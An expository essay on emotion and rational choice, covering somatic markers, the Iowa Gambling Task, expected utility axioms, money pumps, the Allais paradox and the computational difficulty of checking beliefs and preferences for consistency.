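Bechara and colleagues argue that abandoning a habit takes an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland reply that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive those connections also impairs relearning, so the signal probably doesn't need to go through the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a more recent review, argues that bodily responses have no important part in producing emotions.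 Damasio's "as if" loop bypasses the body, which avoids some of this criticism but makes his hypothesis harder to test. If a marker can work without a bodily change, a lack of sweating doesn't show that the marker is missing.

Another version of the game put the penalties first and the rewards later. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, also a review, healthy players still moved to the good decks and patients still did not. The patients are therefore probably not simply drawn to large immediate wins. The result doesn't rule out a failure to relearn, because the good decks pay off only later and would look bad at first.

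Healthy players are not a very high standard of comparison either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the data on the 40 students and found that those who answered the Iowa questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount overall. They took 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, compared with the 50 or so expected from choosing at random. The students seem to have paid more attention to how often a deck lost than to how much. If feeling was summarising their experience, it gave too little weight to rare, large losses.

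The game has since become a standard clinical test. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 studies that compared a total of 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 without. The injured people scored lower by a little over half a standard deviation, and the gap appeared only after the first 20 cards. But smaller studies tended to report larger gaps, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to a fifth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In one study, 15 people with prefrontal damage scored higher than the healthy group. Too few studies described the location of the injuries in enough detail to test whether ventromedial damage is especially harmful, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts.

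Newer studies of brain damage have used other tasks. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* found that five patients with ventromedial damage were less inclined than other patients to persist with a goal. This bears on the role of attention and fits Elliot's habit of drifting away from his work, though at other times he stuck with a task for too long. *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* linked ventromedial damage to impatience for rewards, but only in an exploratory analysis that did not meet the study's statistical threshold. Impatience might explain some of Elliot's business decisions, but it explains the card game poorly because, as Maia and McClelland point out, any loss arrives as soon as the player turns the card.

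### Can analysis spoil a good intuition?

Elliot could analyse his options but felt little about them. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler studied what happens when people with normal feelings analyse them. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the trained tasters' ranking was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who hadn't.

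Wilson and Schooler think listing reasons made people focus on the wrong qualities. A taster may find it easier to mention lumps than to explain why a jam tastes good. This would support the idea that feeling can summarise experience better than a person can describe it. But a student who disagrees with professional tasters isn't necessarily wrong about which jam to buy.

In their second experiment, students made a more serious choice, which psychology courses to take. The researchers asked some to analyse their reasons and others to consider how every piece of information about the courses affected them. Both groups made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which included ratings from students who had taken the courses. Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering every detail made the courses seem more alike. The accountant did something similar when she filled in her table, but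 in the experiment nobody then weighted these students' ratings and added them up. Dawes found that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it, so the students may have stopped after the useful half of the analysis.

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed that people make complex choices better if they stop thinking about them. They called this "deliberation without attention". In one experiment, people read 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. More than half of the distracted group chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of those who had been thinking.

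This finding has not held up. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that earlier work had suggested were most favourable, and found no advantage from distraction. Their review of the earlier studies found that the positive results came from small samples. The task also provides little evidence about feeling, because the best car was the one with the most good features, which anyone could have counted from a written list.

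### When liking something makes it seem safe

A feeling that sums up experience can also mislead people. Paul Slovic and colleagues use the term "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging something by how good or bad it feels overall. They developed the idea to explain why people tend to rate technologies they consider more beneficial as less risky. In reality, more beneficial technologies are likely to be riskier, because people have little reason to accept something both dangerous and useless.

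Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). Students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read short passages, each saying only that a technology's benefits were high or low, or that its risks were high or low, and rated both again. Students who had read that the benefits were high tended to lower their ratings of the risks, although the passage gave no information about risk. Those who had read that the risks were low tended to raise their ratings of the benefits. The unfavourable passages had the reverse effect.

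Another experiment in the same paper found that ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed when people had to answer quickly. This fits a quick overall feeling better than a chain of inferences, although the students may have been reasoning, for instance, that a very useful technology would attract better safety engineering.

A table with separate rows for risk and benefit doesn't remove the problem if the same person fills in both. If the accountant likes the charity, she may overrate its work and underestimate the chance that it will lose its grant. Her liking then counts twice, and the arithmetic can't correct for that. Strong feelings can be a handicap in other tasks too. Bechara and colleagues say that in some of them, patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people.

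### Feeling and caring

These experiments can't show whether a person could care about an outcome without feeling anything. In the card game, the researchers told everyone to try to win money, and in the car study they had already decided which car was best. Elliot's case comes closer, because no one had set his goals. He knew what an employee or a husband ought to do, and he could justify his moral judgements well, but this didn't lead him to act.

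He still wanted some things, though. Damasio mentions that he had a quiet sense of humor, collected junk, left his work for whatever he found more interesting, and occasionally lost his temper briefly. His case shows what can happen when feeling is much weaker, but it doesn't show what a person with no feelings would do.

People can also care about something without feeling much at the time. The accountant may pay into her pension calmly every month, but she would be distressed if the fund collapsed, and that is part of what it means for her to care about her old age. If caring depends on being able to feel that distress, she can write down her values and reason from them on a day when she feels nothing in particular. Elliot could have written down much the same values, but he did not seem upset when he lost all his savings.

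## Why should choices be consistent, and do people accept the reasons?

Nobody can prove that the accountant is wrong to give pay a weight of 5, but other people can check whether her choices are consistent. Suppose a university also offers her a job, and she prefers the bank to the charity, the charity to the university, and the university to the bank. No table of weights and ratings could produce those choices. If the bank's total is higher than the charity's, and the charity's is higher than the university's, then the university's can't be higher than the bank's.

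Decision theorists use axioms to find faults of this sort. Someone who breaks an axiom may have made a mistake, as people do in a long sum, and may be glad to correct it. Or she may have a good reason for her choices, in which case the axiom is a poor guide for her.

### Four axioms

X ≽ Y means that a person likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that she strictly prefers X. The options can be lotteries. For 0 < *p* < 1, the lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives her X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

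| Axiom | In symbols | For the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | For any two jobs, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | If she likes the bank at least as much as the charity, and the charity at least as much as the university, she likes the bank at least as much as the university. |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z | If she prefers the bank to the charity, she prefers a 50% chance of the bank to a 50% chance of the charity, provided she would otherwise stay in her present job. |
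| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y for some *p*, and Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *q* | If she ranks the bank first, the charity second and unemployment last, she would give up the charity for the bank at a small enough risk of unemployment, but not at a large enough one. |

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) states the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern made famous. A person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities come from her choices between lotteries, so they need not match the points in a table like the accountant's.

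But the theorem gives her no reason to obey the axioms. Savage's own reason was the discomfort he felt when someone pointed out a cycle in his preferences. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) quotes a passage in which he wrote that it was much like the discomfort he felt when his beliefs contradicted one another, and that he then found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. People who don't feel that discomfort would need a different reason to obey the axioms.

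### The professor and the dean

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that other people could exploit anyone who has them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens in 1955 with a newly hired professor and a corrupt dean. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is a lot to give up.

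He starts with the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. He now has the job he started with and $60 less. He still prefers the assistant post, so the dean can repeat the same trades. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

If the professor stopped trading, he would be keeping a job he likes less when a better one, by his own ranking, costs only $20. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least some small amount for it. It doesn't matter that such deans are rare, since the story is meant to show that, according to his own preferences, the professor should pay money and gain nothing.

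Looking ahead is a stronger defence. Suppose the first two swaps are free, the last costs $20, and the professor knows about all three in advance. He can work backwards from the last offer, when he would hold the associate post and would pay $20 to get the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship but $20 poorer, and he prefers the assistant post to that. So he accepts the first swap, refuses the second and keeps the assistant post without paying anything.

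A cleverer dean can still get his money. This time, accepting any offer ends the bargaining:

1. The professor can pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate post.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for the assistant post.

At the third offer he would take the assistant post. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and he would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and paying $20 for the full professorship. He prefers the full professorship even after paying $20, so he pays, although he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

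Earlier pumps of this kind assumed that the victim would keep trusting his own good sense even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption by using offers where the choice he is predicted to make always ends the bargaining.

The professor could also defend himself by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson replies that by the third offer he would be turning down a job he prefers to keep to a plan that no longer gets him what he wants. If he changes his preferences to make the plan easier to keep, he has admitted that something was wrong with them. Sticking to the plan would still save him $20, which many people would call sensible, but it works only because he ignores one of his preferences, so it is a poor defence of having all three.

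### Must people be able to rank everything?

Completeness is easier to doubt. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may not prefer either. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. The accountant has a gap too if she can't choose between the bank and the charity, and a slightly higher salary at either one wouldn't change that.

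Gaps also seem to leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the woman owns the egg, and a dealer offers her the album for it. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg. The dealer then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She may accept again, since an extra dollar isn't enough to make her prefer keeping the album. She then has the egg she started with and one dollar less.

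Thornley answers that the agent should never choose anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can think ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump that exploits gaps in her preferences, and she never has to act against a preference.

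Gustafsson objects that an option she no longer has shouldn't affect what she does now. He sees nothing irrational in her taking the egg minus a dollar once she holds the album, so he blames the gap for her loss. He also designs a longer series of offers in which a cautious person with gaps pays at the first step.

Thornley's policy seems a better defence than the professor's plan, because the professor had to turn down a job he preferred, while the woman with the album gives up nothing she prefers. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, but Thornley is responding to a common claim in AI safety, that any sufficiently advanced AI system will maximise expected utility because it would otherwise follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. If a capable agent can adopt his policy, that conclusion doesn't follow, even if rationality doesn't require it to adopt the policy.

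Thornley adds that the "coherence theorems" behind this claim do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation, and money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions that may be false. Gustafsson's full case for transitivity, independence and continuity also relies on completeness, so it fails if completeness does. But his money-pump argument against the professor's cycle doesn't rely on completeness, and neither does his argument for a weaker form of independence. A person can therefore admit she can't rank some things and still have reason to avoid cycles.

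People with gaps in their preferences may still find money pumps hard to avoid. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody starts from the principle that people shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory for people with such gaps will violate transitivity if it includes this principle, which would expose them to money pumps again.

### A lunch in Paris

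The independence axiom has caused the most trouble. In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that the conference proceedings don't mention the problem, so historians have had to infer what Allais showed Savage. Savage later published the problem with prizes in dollars.

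| | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| | 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune. Gamble 4 offers a prize five times as big as Gamble 3's, with almost the same chance of winning.

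To see the inconsistency, write *u* for the value he places on each prize. If he maximises expected utility, his choice of Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that

*u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*($500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

Taking 0.89 *u*($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0)

His choice of Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means that

0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.90 *u*($0) > 0.11 *u*($500,000) + 0.89 *u*($0)

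Taking 0.89 *u*($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 *u*($2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*($0) > 0.11 *u*($500,000)

This is the reverse of the result for the first choice, so no set of values makes both results true. Caution doesn't explain the conflict, because the theory already allows someone to be very cautious, for example by valuing $2,500,000 only slightly more than $500,000.

Savage took the problem seriously and laid it out again as a lottery with 100 tickets.

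| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, both gambles in each pair pay the same, so he considered only the first 11 tickets. For those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices therefore came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original choices.

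Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning and find it sound, but also show how much it depended on intuition. Savage settled the question about the first 11 tickets by consulting what he called his "purely personal taste". The table had prompted a new intuition, and he used it to correct the old one. The axiom ruled out his pair of choices without showing which was wrong, and he could have made them consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead.

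Savage compared his error to that of a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the difference seems trifling beside the price of the car. The man then realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage didn't explain why the second way of looking at the radio is the right one. They add that reasoning gave Savage a new preference for Gamble 3 but couldn't remove his old one for Gamble 4, which had to fade on its own.

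### Why Allais would keep both choices

Mongin shows that Allais meant his problem as an argument about how a rational person may behave, though textbooks often present it as evidence of how people do behave. Almost everyone at the conference, including most supporters of expected utility, already accepted that the theory described real people poorly, and they were arguing about whether people ought to follow it.

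Allais gave two reasons for choosing Gambles 1 and 4. The first is that a very prudent person may place special value on being certain of a large sum. In the second choice, both gambles will probably pay nothing, so she may as well go for the bigger prize. The second is that the chances in a gamble can't be valued separately. If 11 tickets pay $500,000, their value to her depends on whether the other 89 pay the same, which makes her certain of the money, or pay nothing. Independence requires her to ignore that difference.

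Allais thought that rationality required only that people rank their options, use known probabilities and never choose a gamble when another gives them a better chance of doing well at every level of prize. His pair of choices meets these conditions. He also proposed to find out how rational people choose by surveying them. He collected answers from 101 people, many picked for their expertise or training, and 46% violated expected utility in this problem. This is weak evidence, because someone who is good at decision theory or passing exams isn't necessarily rational. Mongin thinks Allais's reasons answer the charge of irrationality but don't show that following the axiom would be irrational.

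Gustafsson thinks the charge stands, because he can construct a money pump for these preferences too. Suppose a coin toss gives someone either Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. She will then pay a small fee to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. Without the swaps, her chances before the toss are 50% for $500,000, 5% for $2,500,000 and 45% for nothing. With the swaps, she has the same chances, minus the fee. If she foresees this, she will pay a smaller fee before the toss to avoid the later offers, although she could have refused every offer for free.

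This shows that her preferences can cost her money when someone splits a gamble into stages. People will accept the argument only if they agree that she should judge each stage without regard to the risks she has already run. According to Mongin, the economist Mark Machina rejected arguments of this kind by denying that all of their principles about choices over time are sound.

### Do people change their minds?

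If most people are like Savage, they should want to correct their choices once they see the problem. Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this with business people in the 1960s. He gave them written arguments for and against the axioms and then interviewed them. Mongin reports that they moved towards the independence axiom during the interviews, but it is hard to tell whether MacCrimmon explained it to them or talked them into it.

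In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 subjects chose between Allais's gambles, read arguments and then chose again. In the second round, 17 of them made Allais's choices. Slovic and Tversky then asked different people to rate the arguments before choosing. These people tended to rate Allais's argument more highly but mostly chose as Savage recommended. Mongin says the researchers couldn't reconcile the two results. The sample was also small, and the money was imaginary.

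Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the first experiment with 147 people, this time with real payments, and confirmed its result. Each person read an argument against whatever she had just chosen. Of the 60 people who had violated Savage's principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading his argument. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to Allais's pair after reading Allais's argument. The number of violators went from 60 to 61, and 50 of the 61 now made the choices Allais defended. Many people evidently didn't hold their first choices very firmly, and good arguments on both sides left the group about as divided as before.

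Other experiments are more favorable to the axioms. For *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They broke independence into six simpler axioms. One requires people to treat a two-stage lottery like a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. When a student chose differently in two such versions, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in each. The student could change either choice, both or neither.

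Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, cycles fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%, and other inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Students might have changed their answers simply because someone had queried them, so the researchers also queried pairs that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent ones. This rules out aimless switching, but students may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge.

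They found no improvement on one axiom, which requires people to ignore outcomes that might have happened but didn't. Allais and Savage disagreed about a closely related point.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people whether they wanted to follow an axiom. They presented six axioms as rules, drawn with coloured circles, that could determine a person's choices between lotteries. Someone who picked the transitivity rule, and then chose A over B and B over C, might be given A rather than C without choosing between them herself. The researchers also offered a "control" version of each axiom with the conclusion reversed, so that the same choices would give her C rather than A. People picked the axioms about 85% of the time and the control versions about 10% of the time, so they weren't just accepting any rule they were offered.

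People who picked an axiom as a rule they wanted to follow violated it about as often as people who hadn't picked it. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people where their own choices conflicted with axioms they had picked. In 47% of cases people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, in 13% they gave up the axiom, and in just over a third they left the conflict as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistakes by people's own standards, but caution against concluding that violations in general are mistakes. In a separate online experiment on the independence axiom, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. They may have been correcting careless mistakes, or they may have been more inclined to defer to a rule.

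### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck combined the results for six axioms. When Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data for each axiom separately, people corrected their choices more for the genuine axiom than for its control in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who picks the bank from three jobs should still pick it after one of the jobs she rejected is withdrawn. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. There was no clear sign of correction for the separate independence axiom, which Savage had violated.

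Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom, even if someone points it out. This is plausible for independence, which involves mixtures of lotteries, but less so for another of the four axioms, consistency, which requires only that people make the same choice each time they face the same two lotteries.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four axioms, including transitivity, but left out the control versions because an absurd rule can make the rule beside it look better than it is. People endorsed the axioms at rates from about 40% to more than 80%.

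Herweg and colleagues also let everyone revise, including people who had rejected an axiom from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck had given that opportunity only to people who endorsed an axiom and then broke it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They called it intentional if she kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it. About a quarter of the patterns they observed were violations they could classify this way, and nearly 70% of those were intentional.

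They could classify only about half of the people. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. The 70% is a share of clear-cut violations by anyone, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47% is a share of violations by people who had already said they wanted to follow the axiom.

The lotteries also differed. Herweg and colleagues chose ones that earlier research suggested would give people a reason to break the axioms, and displayed them so that the reason was easy to see. Their percentages therefore don't show how often people deliberately violate axioms in everyday life, but they do cast doubt on the idea that people who endorse an axiom in the abstract accept it in every case. Someone may agree to transitivity when it is illustrated with a row of coloured circles, then reject it when she sees what she would give up by following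 it.

People still accept transitivity more readily than independence. When researchers show people an obvious cycle in their preferences, most revise them to remove it. People disagree about independence much as Savage and Allais did, and explaining the arguments to them has not settled the matter.

### Regret as a reason

Regret was the reason Herweg and colleagues made visible. They adapted one of their problems from an experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. In that problem, a random draw decides which column applies.

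| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, while Lottery 2 offers only a 38% chance of €9, so Lottery 1 pays 36 cents more on average. Choosing Lottery 2 violates an axiom called stochastic dominance, which even Allais accepted. Yet in the original experiment, which used smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2.

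The columns suggest that regret may explain this. Someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that she could have had €30. With Lottery 2, she can miss out on at most €21. If large regrets hurt much more than small ones, it may be reasonable to give up 36 cents on average to avoid the largest. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that it can be rational to take regret into account, though Herweg and colleagues note that others disagree. Herweg and colleagues' own results also support regret less in this problem than in others, since stochastic dominance was the only axiom for which intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes.

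Regret can also explain Savage's first choices. If he takes Gamble 2 and wins nothing, he knows that he gave up $500,000. He has little reason to blame himself if he wins nothing under Gamble 4, because 89 of the 90 tickets that lose under Gamble 4 would also have lost under Gamble 3.

Suppose he values $500,000 at 10, $2,500,000 at 12 and winning nothing at 0, or at −20 if he gave up a certain fortune to gamble. Gamble 1 is then worth 10, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 − 0.01 × 20, or 9.9. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 × 10, or 1.1, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10 × 12, or 1.2. He therefore maximises expected utility by choosing Gambles 1 and 4. The contradiction disappears because winning nothing is no longer the same outcome in both choices.

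Gustafsson warns that if people can describe outcomes as finely as they like, nobody will ever be inconsistent. The professor could say that he prefers the assistant post only when the alternative is the full professorship, and then his preferences would no longer form a cycle either. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He doesn't think it is rational to care about a past opportunity for its own sake.

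But regret can be an unpleasant experience as well as a belief about a lost opportunity. If Savage would lie awake for a year thinking about the $500,000, that suffering is a consequence of his choice, and he has as much reason to count it as any other. The case for counting it is weaker if he is exaggerating how bad he would feel, or if he could learn to feel less regret.

The accountant valued the charity job at 30 points if its grant fell through. If she expects to spend that year wishing she had gone to the bank, she could lower the figure to 20, provided she hadn't already allowed for the regret when she chose 30. The charity job's expected utility would drop from 58.8 to 56.8. Anyone reading her table could then see how much she was giving up to avoid regret, and ask her whether it was worth it.

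## Can anyone be completely consistent?

People who want to be consistent still have to find the conflicts among their beliefs and preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects often corrected their choices when a researcher pointed out a conflict, but in ordinary life nobody has a researcher to do this.

In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) define consistency for beliefs, preferences and intentions together. A person's attitudes are consistent if she could become fully rational by adding to them, without giving any up. Suppose the accountant intends to join a choir, believes she must leave work by six to do so, and hasn't yet decided to leave by six. She is still consistent, because she can add the missing intention. But if her preferences among the three jobs form a cycle, she is inconsistent, because she can't become fully rational without giving up one of those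 preferences.

Consistency is therefore a weaker requirement than full rationality. Several famous results that seem to rule out even consistency actually prove something narrower.

### Too many combinations to check

An inconsistency can be spread over many statements. The accountant might believe that if she takes the bank job she will work late, that if she works late she will miss choir, and that she will take the bank job and not miss choir. Any two of these could be true together, but all three can't, so she wouldn't find the inconsistency by checking her beliefs in pairs.

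The surest method is to check every combination of true and false. With *n* independent statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The table shows how long it takes to check them all at one per microsecond.

| Statements | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 million billion years |

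The last figure is about three million times the age of the universe. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto use the same example and add that people's beliefs depend on far more than 100 statements.

If statements are consistent, a search can stop at the first case in which they are all true. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues think people search this way, by imagining one possibility and seeing whether everything fits. In one of their experiments, people judged whether three statements about a chair could all be true and, if so, described the chair. They were right 97% of the time when the first possibility that came to mind fitted all three statements, but 39% of the time when they had to discard it and think of another.

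People also tend to forget what a statement rules out. Suppose exactly one of these two statements is true: "The tray is portable" and "The tray is not both beautiful and heavy." If the tray is portable, the second statement must be false, so the tray is both beautiful and heavy. Yet most people say the tray could be portable and not beautiful. People correctly answered 27% of problems with this kind of trap, compared with 86% of similar problems without one. Only 11 of the 459 participants went against the trend. People therefore have difficulty with just two or three statements, far fewer than it takes for the number of combinations to become a problem for a computer.

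### Is there a faster way?

The figure of 40 million billion years applies only to someone who tries every combination. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call the set of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve P, and the set for which a fast method can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes NP. Consistency is in NP, because anyone can quickly check that a given combination makes every statement true. It is also *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

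Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems, including this one and deciding whether a set of statements is consistent, are equivalent, so either all of them can be solved quickly or none can.

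Most experts think no algorithm can solve these problems quickly, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow described this question, known as P versus NP, as the biggest open problem in mathematics and did not expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long these problems must take to solve. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ.

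The refutation makes little difference to anyone checking her beliefs. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says the new method takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps when each condition involves at most three statements. For a million statements, √log *n* is about 3.7, so the exponent falls from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constants. That is still far too many steps to carry out.

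These results concern the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that people solve this kind of problem "all the time in practice", for example to verify that a design works as intended. If P and NP differ, no method can quickly check every possible set of beliefs for consistency, but this doesn't show whether anyone's actual beliefs are among the hard cases.

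### Repairing a set of preferences

A computer can easily find cycles in preferences by treating each preference as an arrow from one option to another and checking whether any path leads back to its start. Deciding which preferences to give up to break a cycle is harder.

One approach is to look for the ranking that agrees with as many of the person's comparisons as possible. A random ranking agrees with half of them on average, because it is equally likely to put any two options in either order. Venkatesan Guruswami, Rajsekar Manokaran and Prasad Raghavendra (2008) showed in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* that doing noticeably better can be extremely difficult. Even if some ranking agrees with 99% of the comparisons, no fast method is guaranteed to find one that agrees with more than 51%. The same is true if 99% and 51% are replaced by figures arbitrarily close to 100% and 50%.

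Their proof assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in 2026. Aaronson reprints a precise statement of it by the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz. It involves a clock with a large prime number *p* of hours, a set of unknown times, and a list of equations that each give the difference between two of the times. The conjecture is that finding times that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of times satisfies 99% of them. Now that the conjecture has been proved, the result about rankings depends only on P and NP being different.

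The difficult cases involve many options and leave most pairs uncompared. Even if someone has compared every pair, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-hard, but *How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) gives a fast method that comes as close to it as the user wants. For instance, the user could ask for a ranking that contradicts at most 1% more comparisons than the best one does. Small cases are easier still, since a laptop can try all 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten jobs.

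A committee with scattered comparisons of hundreds of projects might therefore struggle to make them consistent. The accountant would not have that difficulty with her three jobs, but three rankings fit her preferences equally well, since each keeps two preferences and breaks the third. The computer can list those rankings, but she has to say which preference matters least to her.

### The author who expects mistakes

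Some philosophers argue that a sensible person would accept certain inconsistencies even if she could find them all. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain some mistakes. She can't be right about everything, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false.

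Both attitudes are reasonable. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has good reason to believe each individual claim and also to believe that at least one is wrong.

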